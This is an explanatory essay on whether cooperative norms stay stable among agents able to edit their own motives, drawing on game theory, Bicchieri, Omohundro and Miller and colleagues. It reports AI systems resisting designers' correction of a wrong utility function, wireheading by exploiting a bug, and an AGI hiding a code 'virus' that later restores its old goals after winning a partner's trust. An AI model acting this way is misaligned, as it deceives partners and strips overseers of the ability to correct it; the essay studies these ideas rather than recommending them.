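# Whether cooperative norms stay stable among agents that can edit their own motives

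## What a cooperative norm is and what it means to edit a motive

A cooperative norm is a shared rule for cooperating that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to expect the same of them. Examples include repaying favours and doing a fair share of a joint job. These norms usually rely on motives like guilt about cheating, loyalty to a partner and anger at people who cheat. People mostly can't switch these motives off at will, which is part of what makes the norms dependable.

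An agent that could rewrite its own motives might choose to make itself trustworthy, or it might remove its guilt once guilt worked against its interests. Philosophers have explored this possibility by imagining drugs that change social feelings, and engineers now build software agents that revise parts of themselves as they run. Whether cooperative norms would stay stable among such agents is largely a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

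### The problem that norms have to solve

The standard model of the problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the four possible payoffs a letter each. R is the reward both players get for cooperating, P the punishment both get for defecting, T the temptation payoff of a player who defects alone, and S the "sucker" payoff of a player who cooperates alone. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the game looks like this (your payoff comes first in each cell):

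| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, you get 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, you get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for you in both cases, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. The other player can reason the same way, so you both defect and get 1 each, although you would have gotten 3 each if you had both cooperated.

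Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Mutual cooperation is not one because either player could gain 2 by defecting alone.

Evolutionary stability is a related idea that doesn't assume that players reason. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to study animal conflict. The online primer tecoevo's *Evolutionary Game Theory* defines a strategy as evolutionarily stable if no rare mutant can invade once the strategy is common. In a large population that meets at random, with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns 3x on average and a defector earns 5x + (1 − x), or 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore earn 1 + x more than cooperators at every possible mix. If higher earners attract more imitators or leave more offspring, defectors take over, so defection is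 evolutionarily stable here and cooperation is not.

The public goods game is the usual model for more than two players. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) used a typical version. Four players hold 10 units each and choose how many to put into a common pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among them. Each unit in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. Each player ends up with 16 units if everyone gives everything, and 10 if nobody gives. But if one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, that player ends up with 22 and the others with 12 each. Punishing that player might help, but it also lowers the punisher's payoff, and a cooperator who leaves the punishing to others is a second-order free rider.

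### When a shared rule is a norm

People often do cooperate in situations with this structure. One explanation is that a norm has changed what they want, which the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri makes precise in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population when enough members know that it applies to a type of situation and prefer to follow it if they believe both that enough others follow it ("empirical expectations") and that enough others think they ought to follow it ("normative expectations"). Some people conform only if they also think the others might reward or punish them.

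The key word in the definition is "conditions". Someone who follows the norm would stop wanting to if they learned that others don't follow it, or that nobody minds when it is broken. The definition also implies that a norm can exist even when people don't act on it. Bicchieri's example comes from the anthropologist Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They would have had little reason to do this unless they still had a norm of reciprocity.

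This conditional preference distinguishes a cooperative norm from a habit, a convention and a moral motive. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, which a person would keep up even after learning that everybody else had stopped. Driving on the right is a convention. It depends on what others do, but once everyone drives on the right nobody is tempted to drive on the left, whereas a cooperative norm has to overcome a standing temptation to break it. A moral motive, at least in principle, holds whatever others do. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, illustrates the difference with excuses. "Nobody else pays" is a reasonable defence for not paying one's dues, but a similar excuse is no defence for an atrocity. In practice the line is less firm, since the recollections of concentration camp survivors and SS officers cited in *The Rules We Live By* show how far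 even a horror of killing can wear away when everyone nearby kills.

Kindness is harder to tell from norm-following, since both lead to cooperation. Bicchieri proposes separating them with an experiment in which a player is told that the other side will move next and must do the opposite, so the only possible outcomes are exploiting and being exploited. A benevolent person would rather be exploited, if the sacrifice is not too great. Someone who cooperates only because of a norm has no reason to choose this. The distinction matters once motives become editable, because two people who behave alike may have different motives, and an edit that stops one of them cooperating may not affect the other.

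*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) gives evidence on how many people are conditional in this sense, from online experiments with 14,034 participants. Participants moved a circle across a screen past a red traffic light while losing money every second. The stated rule was to wait for green. Nobody enforced it, breaking it hurt no one, and waiting cost about half the money, yet between 55 and 70 percent waited. New participants then said what they would do at each of five levels of other people's compliance with the rule, or disapproval of breaking it. About a fifth said they would wait at every level, and roughly 30 percent would wait only if enough others complied or disapproved. Another 29 to 34 percent would never wait, and the rest gave answers with no steady pattern.

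Those shares are not estimates for cooperation, because the rule was arbitrary and obeying it helped nobody. They do suggest that the people who keep a rule going follow it for different reasons. An edit that removed all concern for what others do and think would stop the conditional followers from obeying, but would not affect the fifth who obey unconditionally.

Identical cooperation also seems to arise in different ways among AI agents. Muralidharan and colleagues had small language models play the public goods game and, after every round, privately asked each agent which contribution it considered typical and which acceptable. Asking alone raised contributions in all four model families, by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10. The agents also agreed more closely about what was typical than about what was acceptable. These were small, older models, and each agent saw its earlier answers in later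 rounds, so the questions worked partly as a nudge.

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, prefer to keep psychology out of the definition. They define a norm as a regularity in a group's behaviour that members maintain by affecting things in which the others have a stake, and that could have settled differently in another group under similar conditions. An agent has a stake in something if a threat to it changes the agent's behaviour. Researchers can therefore use the definition without guessing at a machine's inner life. Editing is still a problem, because an agent that can change what it wants can change what it has a stake in.

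### Gaining 5 and wanting 5

The numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma are material payoffs, the resources or success an agent gains regardless of what it wants. The agent acts on its subjective utility, which is how it ranks the outcomes given its present motives. This ranking can differ from the ranking by material payoff.

Suppose a player feels guilty about exploiting a cooperator, and the guilt is equivalent to losing 3 units. Defecting against a cooperator still brings in the full 5, but that outcome is now worth only 2 to the player, less than the 3 from cooperating. The player feels no guilt about defecting against a defector and still prefers the resulting 1 to the 0 from cooperating. The player has become a reciprocator, an agent that wants to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Any guilt above 2 would have this effect.

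Two such players are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma as they see it. They face a coordination game, with one equilibrium in which both cooperate and another in which both defect. Bicchieri argues that this is how a cooperative norm works in general: it transforms the game for those who follow it, and only while their expectations hold. (Bicchieri's norm follower ranks exploiting a cooperator even below mutual defection, which with these payoffs takes a guilt between 4 and 5.)

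A player's choice also depends on what they expect the other to do. Let p be the probability the player assigns to the other cooperating, and g the weight of the guilt. Cooperating is worth 3p, and defecting is worth (5 − g)p + (1 − p). Cooperating is therefore better when p is greater than 1/(g − 1). A player with a guilt of 3 needs to think the other more likely than not to cooperate, while one with a guilt of 4.5 will cooperate if p is above about 29 percent. A norm can thus collapse among people with good motives just because they have stopped trusting one another. Bicchieri points to repeated experiments in which cooperation starts high and drops steeply as soon as some players defect.

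Bicchieri doubts that guilt is what makes people follow norms. On her view, people feel guilty because they already accept that others are entitled to expect something of them, and this acceptance motivates them. Someone surrounded by liars feels no guilt about lying. If Bicchieri is right, an agent could delete its guilt and go on cooperating, so long as it still regarded the others' expectations as legitimate. It would stop following the norm if it instead edited the conditional preference itself.

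Other motives make payoff and utility differ more than guilt does. Sandberg and Fabiano (2017), in *Moral Enhancement*, simulated a population whose members can change their own social preferences. They scored each agent separately on "vitality", its own benefit, and "satisfaction", how well things went by its own standards. A pure altruist who cooperates with a defector in the dilemma above has a vitality of 0 and a satisfaction of 5.

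### What counts as a motive edit

A motive edit is a deliberate change an agent makes to what it wants, rather than to what it believes or does. Many changes that make an agent more cooperative are not motive edits.

Learning can change an agent's behavior without editing its motives. A player who learns that cooperating today keeps a valuable partner for tomorrow may cooperate for years, but would still take the payoff of 5 for defecting if it were safe to do so. Similarly, when a norm follower stops cooperating after meeting too many cheats, only their expectations of others have changed.

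Making a promise is also different from editing a motive. If a player signs a contract with a fine of 3 for defecting against a cooperator, the temptation falls from 5 to 2, as it did with guilt, and the player now cooperates with cooperators. But the fine reduces the material payoff itself, while guilt reduces only its appeal. A partner who wants reassurance therefore has to check whether someone will collect the fine in the first case, and whether the guilt is real in the second. A promise without a fine changes neither the payoff nor its appeal, unless the promiser already cares about keeping promises.

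Replacing agents is the change most easily confused with editing their motives, because the population can look the same afterwards. The simulation by Sandberg and Fabiano includes both. Agents shift their own preferences towards those of agents who seem to be doing better, and in some runs the program also replaces the poorest 5 percent with new agents. An agent's current motives influence what it becomes when it edits itself, but the program removes agents based only on their material payoff.

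People can already edit their motives, though slowly and often only in part. Someone with a bad temper, for example, can practise until provocation bothers them less. A change in motive counts as an edit only if it is deliberate. When guilt gives way to complacency in a violent community, as Bicchieri describes, motives have changed, but this isn't an edit because nobody set out to change them.

Drugs might speed up changes in motive. Sandberg and Fabiano cite studies in which people with depleted serotonin were more likely to keep overharvesting a shared resource, and others that linked doses of oxytocin to trust and generosity. These effects fall far short of choosing one's motives, and Sandberg and Fabiano call the near-term prospect of radical change uncertain.

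Editing a motive is a less remote idea for machines. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents that update their own model weights, memories, skills and workflow rules as they operate. Much of this is ordinary learning that leaves the agent's goals unchanged, such as finding a better routine for booking flights. An agent that can rewrite the file containing its stated values comes closer to editing a motive, provided the file controls what the agent pursues and not just what it says it values.

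### Binding and unbinding

Two purely self-interested players in the dilemma can use editing to commit themselves to cooperation. If each installs a guilt of 3 and can count on the other to do the same, and so to cooperate, their payoffs rise from 1 each to 3 each. But if one player secretly deletes the guilt just before choosing, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both delete it, they return to 1 each and gain nothing from the ability to edit. An agent with guilt might not want to delete it, because by its current motives exploiting a cooperator is worth only 2, compared with 3 for cooperating. An agent that judged by material payoff would delete it at once.

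The ability to edit motives can keep a cooperative norm stable or make it collapse, depending on whether edits are visible, reversible, fast and copied.

Visibility matters because an agent's guilt gives others no reason to trust it if they cannot see it. Observability is the probability that an agent sees the true motives of the agent it meets. Reversibility matters too, because an agent that can never undo an edit is stuck with its mistakes, but an edit it can undo at will reassures nobody. Restoring an old setting does not always undo a bad edit, since a self-updating agent may have built later changes on top of it. Chen and colleagues found little evidence so far on repairing those later changes.

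Fast editing can make it useless to inspect an agent's motives. If an agent needs a month to change its motives, the ones its partner inspects today will still be there tomorrow, but if it needs only a second, it can pass the inspection and edit itself before it acts. The reach of a single edit depends on how easily motives can be copied. Human motives spread slowly, through evolution and upbringing, and no one can transfer a conscience directly to someone else. An agent can copy a file of values unaltered to a thousand others, and can do so just as easily after removing guilt from it.

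## When an agent would change what it wants, and whether the change lasts

An agent that can edit its motives may have no reason to. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost any advanced AI system would protect its goals from modification, and his reasoning applies to any agent that plans ahead. If it held without exception, selfish agents would never make themselves capable of guilt, and agents that already felt guilt would never remove it, so the ability to edit motives would make little difference to cooperative norms.

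### Why agents usually keep their goals

The argument assumes that an agent picks the action it expects to best satisfy its present wants. Editing a motive is also an action, and its main effect is to change which wants guide the agent from then on. A later self with different wants will usually do less for what the agent wants now, so the agent will usually expect to do better by leaving its motives alone.

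*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that wants to make paperclips and considers wanting to make thumbtacks instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, so it will almost certainly keep wanting to make paperclips.

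The same goes for guilt in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose player A cares only about material payoff, and player B's move is fixed regardless of A's motives. If B cooperates, a guilt of 3 at betraying a cooperator would make A cooperate too, and A would get 3 instead of 5. If B defects, A gets 1 with or without the guilt. Installing the guilt can therefore lower A's payoff but can't raise it.

### When others can see the goal

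The third step of the argument is qualified by "usually", and Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) lists three exceptions. An agent might have a goal about its own goals, such as wanting the utility function stored inside it to equal zero. It might also delete unused parts of a very long goal to save memory. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is the one that matters for cooperation. It arises when other agents can see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly. Omohundro's example is a taste for revenge that deters attackers, but the reasoning also applies to motives for cooperating.

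In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro adds cases in which the agent is under pressure. A system that has run out of money might accept payment for wanting to promote a marketer's products. A defeated military system might give up some of its goals to escape destruction, and a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation" to stay out of prison, adding respect for the law to its goals. Each system still judges the edit by its old goals, and accepts it because refusing would be even worse for those goals.

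Miller and colleagues state three conditions that should cover most cases where an agent would edit its goal: it expects to do better, by its old goal, if it edits; it cares how other agents will treat it; and those agents can at least partly see its goal. The first is enough by itself, but an agent will rarely expect to do better unless others matter to it and can tell that it has changed.

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can serve its current goal better by replacing it than by only changing its behavior, because others sometimes respond to the goal itself. They imagine a villain with a gun and a brain scanner who will shoot you unless you change what you want, so acting differently wouldn't be enough.

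The Prisoner's Dilemma gives the same result without a gun if the players take turns. B looks at A's motives and moves first, then A sees B's move and replies. Both players start out selfish.

If A stays selfish, it will defect whatever B does, so B would get 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. B therefore defects too, and both get 1.

Now suppose A first edits itself to feel guilt worth 3 if it betrays a cooperator. Betrayal is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to A, so A becomes a reciprocator and will return B's cooperation. B can now expect 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so B cooperates and both get 3. A selfish A would choose this edit because it raises A's material payoff from 1 to 3. B doesn't have to edit anything or care about A. The analysis gets harder when both sides choose their motives at the same time.

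A's guilt could also depend on what B expects. *Guilt in Games* (2007) models guilt as a deduction from material payoff that grows with how far a player lets the other down. If B is sure that A will cooperate, B expects 3 and gets 0 after a betrayal, so B's disappointment is 3. If B thinks A will cooperate with probability q, B expects 3q, and the disappointment is 3q. If A's guilt equals B's disappointment, it exceeds the 2 needed to prevent betrayal only when q is above two thirds.

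A could allow for this by making itself more sensitive to guilt. A selfish B cooperates only if 3q is at least 1, the payoff from defecting. So when B cooperates, A can infer that a betrayal would disappoint B by at least 1. If A's guilt is more than twice B's disappointment, it will always be large enough.

A promise would have worked less well than the edit. Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that promises to reward Alice for being nice to it. Once Alice has been nice, the AGI would only lose by giving her the reward. Alice can foresee this, so she has no reason to be nice.

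A reputation for honesty often solves this problem, because an agent that expects to need trust again has a reason to keep its word. But Miller and colleagues argue that reputation is less useful when agents can edit their own motives. An agent that publicly breaks a promise can win back trust by visibly giving itself a strong dislike of breaking promises. It therefore has less to lose by cheating, so others have less reason to rely on its concern for its reputation.

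The option to edit motives can also damage trust in agents that never use it, because refusing to edit can look bad. Miller and colleagues compare the option to a spell that would force you to tell the truth on a first date or at a criminal trial. If everyone knows that you could cast it on yourself, they will trust you less when you don't.

An agent that edits its motives doesn't always benefit from becoming kinder or more honest. If A became a pure altruist, it would cooperate whatever B did, and a selfish B would defect and take the 5. Miller and colleagues show the risk of honesty with an example in which an AGI must defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who can't tell only raids the fields. If the AGI can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker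 can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and the AGI loses the castle half the time. If everyone knows the AGI can lie, the attacker can't rely on what it says, and the AGI never loses more than the fields.

How much an agent would edit its goal also depends on how many other agents there are and how powerful they are. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI far stronger than everyone else to leave its goal alone, because it doesn't need good treatment from anyone. One that has to deal with a few powerful agents would probably make some changes. If many equals compete for barely enough resources, each might gain by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a more attractive partner, until almost none of it is left. The agents could avoid this by agreeing on a limit, but each would be tempted to break the agreement.

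Smarter agents should also be better at finding useful edits. This is the paper's argument against the strong orthogonality thesis, the claim that in any environment nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any goal. The argument is informal and rests on small examples like the castle, so it is better evidence that such edits can benefit the agent than that they would be common.

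### Choosing a conscience

Economists and philosophers asked similar questions about people decades earlier. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), the economist Robert Frank asked whether a purely self-interested person would choose to have a conscience. Blushing may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank's model selects tastes for how well they help people commit to actions that will look unattractive later, and the resulting tastes are very different from those in standard economic models.

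A's guilt is a taste of this kind, and B's view of A's motives serves the same purpose as the blush. But a blush is good evidence only because people can't easily stop themselves from blushing, and an agent that can edit its motives might be able to stop itself.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier proposed a solution that doesn't require agents to change what they want. He argued that it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", someone who is disposed to cooperate with others of the same disposition even when they would gain more by defecting. An A with this disposition cooperates but still wants the 5 more than the 3, so adopting the disposition isn't a motive edit by the definition used here.

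The main objection is that a rational agent would still defect when its turn came. By the time A acts, B has already cooperated and can't take it back. A prefers 5 to 3, so a rational A would defect and take the 5. B can predict this, so B would defect too. The philosopher Mark Vorobej made a similar objection to Gauthier's account of nuclear deterrence, arguing that it can't be rational to intend an act that would be irrational to carry out.

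Gauthier reasons in the opposite direction. As Duncan MacIntosh explains in *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991), Gauthier holds that if forming an intention is the best choice, the intention is rational, and so is the act that carries it out. Critics may feel that this only relabels the problem, because A still chooses the outcome it likes less.

MacIntosh's own solution does involve a motive edit. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) argues that when others respond to your preferences, rationality can require you to replace them with whichever preferences would best serve the original ones. If A is selfish, it should install the guilt because doing so best serves its selfish preferences, then later cooperate because that best serves its new ones. A never has to choose an outcome it likes less. MacIntosh mainly discusses edits that support threats,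 but also applies the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

People normally want a thing because they like its features, or because it leads to something else they want. MacIntosh adds a more unusual reason, that wanting it may itself be useful. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, for example, someone offers you a million dollars if, tonight, you intend to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You don't have to drink it to keep the money, but you can hardly intend to drink it if you know you'll have no reason to. MacIntosh advises that you start wanting to drink it, and then drink it.

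MacIntosh argues that getting the money wouldn't make you drop this want, even though it would have served its purpose. The reason for adopting a preference is different from what the preference is for. You adopted this one to get the money, but you now want to drink the poison for its own sake, and having the money doesn't satisfy that desire. In the same way, A installs its guilt to win B's cooperation, but the guilt is about betraying B, so it gives A a reason to cooperate even after B has moved.

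One of Kavka's two further objections was that seeing the advantage of a preference isn't enough to make you have it, so you would need conditioning or surgery. MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational agent could change its preferences directly, but accepts that less rational agents might have to arrange the change and weigh its drawbacks. Kavka's objection matters less for an agent that can rewrite its own motives, because it already has the means to change them.

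Kavka also called the change a corruption, because the new preferences lead to actions that are wrong by the old ones. MacIntosh agrees that it would be irrational to add a preference that conflicts with the rest and then act on it against one's overall ranking. But if the whole ranking changes consistently, the new agent looks corrupt only by its old preferences, and by those preferences the change was the right choice. This seems a good reply to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't prove that the new motives are morally better. A selfish agent could use the same reasoning to make itself cruel if cruelty served its interests.

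MacIntosh also recommends that agents change their preferences as little as possible. In the toxin puzzle, an agent should come to like only the nausea that comes with this kind of deal, not nausea in general. Likewise, an agent that makes itself want to retaliate should want to do so only against attackers whom this desire could have deterred, since retaliating against anyone else would serve no purpose.

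This advice is a problem for cooperative norms because it doesn't protect people who cooperate unconditionally. Suppose B would have cooperated with anyone. Then A's guilt gained it nothing, and lowers its payoff by 2 by making it pass up the 5. If A followed MacIntosh's advice strictly, it would feel guilty only about betraying people who would have defected against a selfish A, so it would cooperate with cautious partners and exploit unconditional cooperators. Some participants in the traffic-light experiment obeyed the rule in this unconditional way.

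### Whether A would delete the guilt

A version of the main objection applies to agents that can edit themselves. Guilt keeps A from betraying B, but A might delete its guilt and then betray B. Whether A would do this depends on what its guilt is about.

A might care about not betraying B. A might instead only dislike feeling guilty. Here is how each version of A would value its options after B has cooperated:

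| What A does | A's material payoff | Value if A cares about not betraying B | Value if A only dislikes feeling guilty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keeps the guilt and cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keeps the guilt and defects | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Deletes the guilt and defects | 5 | 2 | 5 |

If A cares about not betraying B, deleting its guilt doesn't help, because A chooses by its present motives. By those motives, betraying B is worth 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. If A did delete its guilt, it wouldn't mind the betrayal afterwards. The deletion would therefore be a lasting edit, meaning one that the agent, judging by its new motives, doesn't want to undo.

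If A only dislikes feeling guilty, it will delete the guilt and defect, because that raises its score from 3 to 5. If B foresees this, B defects at the start and both are back to 1. Some agents might keep switching between selfish and altruistic motives.

The two versions of A behave identically as long as neither can edit its motives. Bicchieri's doubts about guilt, which seemed to be about human psychology, become practical once agents can edit. A partner then needs to know not only that A would feel bad about cheating, but also whether A would take a pill that stopped it from feeling bad.

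Omohundro makes a similar distinction with a chess-playing robot. A robot that wants to win games has to play chess, but one that wants the highest possible number in its win counter can just change the number. Researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centers and ignored food. Miller and colleagues think observers of such a robot were wrong about its goal, not that the robot abandoned it. By the same reasoning, if A deletes its guilt to feel better, it was never concerned about B.

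### Judging by present or future wants

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when an agent would leave its goals unchanged. At each step in their model, an agent acts on the world and picks the utility function (or the policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. Each moment has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ below 1 makes later moments count for less. They compared three kinds of agent.

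A "hedonistic" agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best plan is to install a function that gives every possible outcome a 1, for a total of 1/(1 − γ), the highest score possible. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1 permanently, after which it has no reason to play well.

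An "ignorant" agent evaluates the future by its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if it will always choose the way it does now. It doesn't see that an edit will change what it does later, so it is indifferent between editing and not editing, and could ruin itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but it correctly predicts that its edited self will act differently. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function in the situations it actually reaches. The agent might still rewrite its code to run faster. A realistic chess program that found the bug would leave its utility function unchanged, because a version of itself that was satisfied with everything would win fewer games.

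The proof assumes that the agent knows what its edits will do, and that neither its utility nor its beliefs about how the world will respond depend on the edits themselves. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption about beliefs as mainly technical, but it excludes Omohundro's exception, in which other agents see an edit and react to it. Selfish A installs guilt because B will respond, so the theorem doesn't apply to that edit.

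The theorem does apply after B has moved, because B can no longer react to anything A does to itself. If A is realistic and cares about not betraying B, it will keep the guilt. If A only dislikes feeling guilty, its utility depends on whether the guilt is still installed, so the theorem doesn't cover A even if A is realistic. A hedonistic A would delete its guilt however much it cared about B today, because it would judge the betrayal by the wants that remained after the deletion. It wouldn't stop at deleting guilt, since it could score even higher by making itself delighted with every outcome.

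So a partner has to know both what A wants and which wants it uses to judge the future. If A has the right motive but judges the future by the wrong wants, it is still unsafe to cooperate with.

Everitt and colleagues point out that if designers gave a realistic agent the wrong utility function, it would resist their attempts to correct it. A mistaken motive can last as long as a good one. If A installed a sense of loyalty that made it cooperate with people who were exploiting it, A might see the losses clearly and still not want to change.

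### Later edits and hidden switches

An agent that doesn't want to undo an edit may still agree to another one. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their goals to give paperclips and thumbtacks equal weight. A powerful third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their shared goal the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The AGI that once wanted only paperclips now wants to get rid of them, after two edits that each seemed worthwhile when it made them.

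To prevent this, the paperclip maker could have used its first edit to also give itself a strong dislike of any later edit that would be worse by its original goal. An agent that did this with every edit would accept a new one only if it was an improvement by all of its past goals.

Partners should check which version of the agent must approve edits under such a safeguard. Suppose A's guilt came with a rule allowing any edit its old selfish self would have welcomed. Once B had cooperated, the rule would let A delete the guilt, because the selfish A would have welcomed getting 5 instead of 3. B is safe only if A's current self, with the guilt, must also accept every new edit. Miller and colleagues likewise expect partners to trust an agent less if its past selves have made its present goal easier to change.

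A selfish A might also plan from the start to get its old motives back. It would do best by winning B's trust with real guilt and then losing the guilt in time to take the 5. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI could do this by hiding a virus near its code that would later restore its old utility function. The reversal would have to be involuntary, because by then the AGI wouldn't want to go back. B could inspect A's motives, find that the guilt was genuine, and still end up with 0.

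If B thinks there is a probability r that A has a hidden switch that will go off before A replies, cooperating is worth 3(1 − r) to B, while defecting is still worth 1, so B will cooperate only if r is below two thirds. B can be quite suspicious of A and still cooperate, but only because mutual cooperation is worth three times as much as mutual defection in this game.

Once A has the guilt, it too wants to find the switch. A would now get 2 from betraying and 3 from cooperating, so it would sacrifice up to r units to remove a switch it thought would go off with probability r. The forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* suggests treating an agent's edited successor as another player whose cooperation the agent needs to secure. Here the successor also has to protect itself from the agent that created it.

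The agent may not be able to rely on its memory to find a switch. In a story that opens their paper, Miller and colleagues describe an AGI that doesn't remember planting a switch but realizes that its past self could have given it false memories. It uses a lot of computing power to search itself, and briefly considers self-destruction in case the search misses something. Precautions like these make editing less attractive. If B won't cooperate until A has searched itself for switches, and the search lowers A's payoff by more than the 2 units that A gains from B's cooperation, a selfish A does better by never installing the guilt.

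## Preferences chosen as moves in a game

In the examples so far, only A edited its motives, and B responded. If both players can edit, each must choose its motives without knowing what the other will choose. Economists model this as a game with two stages. In the first stage, each player picks a utility function. Each then sees what the other picked, and in the second stage they play the original game, reaching a Nash equilibrium under their new utility functions. Only material payoff counts toward the final score.

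The players therefore start out selfish, and a new motive is worth having only if it earns more than the old one would have. (The same model can describe evolution, where nobody chooses and the motives that earn more simply spread.)

### Selfish, altruist or reciprocator

Suppose there are three motives to choose from. A selfish player wants material payoff and always defects. An altruist wants the other player to do well and always cooperates. A reciprocator, with its guilt of 3, does whatever it expects the other to do. These are the material payoffs, with yours first:

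| | Other is selfish | Other is an altruist | Other is a reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are selfish | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| You are an altruist | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| You are a reciprocator | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 or 1, 1 |

The last cell has two entries because two reciprocators can settle on cooperating or on defecting.

Two altruists get 3 each, but either would get 5 by choosing to be selfish instead, so this pair of choices isn't an equilibrium. An altruist and a reciprocator also get 3 each, but that pair isn't an equilibrium either, because the reciprocator would get 5 by choosing to be selfish.

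Two reciprocators who cooperate are in equilibrium. If one chose to be selfish, the other would see this and defect, which would lower the selfish player's payoff from 3 to 1. A player who chose altruism instead would still get 3.

Two selfish players are in equilibrium as well. A selfish partner defects against everyone, so the highest payoff you can get is 1, which you already have. Being able to choose motives makes cooperation possible in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't guarantee it.

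A selfish player facing a reciprocator should change its preferences, and its safest choice is to become an altruist. This guarantees it a payoff of 3, whereas if it became a reciprocator too, both players might defect.

Several of these comparisons are ties, so the equilibria are less secure than they look. Against a selfish player, a reciprocator gets the same payoff of 1 as another selfish player would, so a player can become a reciprocator without losing anything, even if nobody else has. In a cooperating pair, a player can also become an altruist without losing anything, but the other can then gain by turning selfish. In a whole population, all three types may persist. Poulsen and Poulsen, in *Endogenous Preferences and Social-Dilemma Institutions*, found that selfish, altruistic and reciprocal preferences coexist under a wide range of rules for such dilemmas.

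### Why reciprocity works and altruism doesn't

Real agents might have many more than three motives to choose from. *Mental Equilibrium and Strategic Emotions* (Winter, Méndez-Naya and García-Jurado, 2017) lets players choose any utility function. It calls an outcome a "mental equilibrium" if, for some set of utility functions, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium among players who act on those functions and no player could raise its material payoff by choosing a different one. A switch counts as profitable if at least one equilibrium of the resulting game would give the player a higher material payoff, so the definition assumes that players are optimistic about switching.

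With two players who don't randomize, an outcome is a mental equilibrium exactly when each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting guarantees a player at least 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both mental equilibria, but the outcome in which one player exploits the other is not, because the exploited player gets 0.

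Winter and colleagues also worked out which motives can support mutual cooperation, leaving aside players who are indifferent between two outcomes. Suppose A and B both cooperate. A must prefer cooperating with a cooperator to exploiting one, or it would defect. A must also prefer to defect against a defector, or B could give itself a fixed desire to defect and get 5 while A went on cooperating. The same is true of B, so both must be reciprocators. Neither can then gain by choosing different motives, because only exploiting the other is worth more than 3, and a reciprocator doesn't cooperate with a defector.

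Moderate altruism doesn't solve the problem. Say A values each unit that B gains as much as b units of its own. If B cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3b to A and defecting is worth 5, so A cooperates only if b is at least two thirds. If B defects, cooperating is worth 5b and defecting is worth 1 + b, so A cooperates whenever b is above one quarter. Any altruism strong enough to stop A from cheating a cooperator therefore also lets a defector exploit A.

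This depends on the payoffs, though. Winter and colleagues overstate their result when they write in their introduction that it rules out altruism as the source of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the first dilemma they analyze, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, and a cooperator who is exploited gets −4. Exploiting gives 5 and mutual defection gives 1, as here. A player who gives the other's payoff half the weight of its own would value cooperating with a cooperator at 6 and exploiting one at 3. Against a defector, it would value cooperating at −1.5 and defecting at 1.5. This altruist behaves like a reciprocator, and two of them could sustain cooperation.

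A dislike of inequality has similarly mixed results. It works in the dilemma used here if a player dislikes being ahead so much that they prefer 3 each to getting 5 while the other gets 0. It fails in a lopsided dilemma from Winter and colleagues, where mutual cooperation gives one player 40 and the other 60. If the player who would get 40 defects, both get 45, so defecting gives that player more money and an equal split. The result depends on how a player ranks the four outcomes, and the reciprocator's ranking is the one that works in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

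### What randomizing changes

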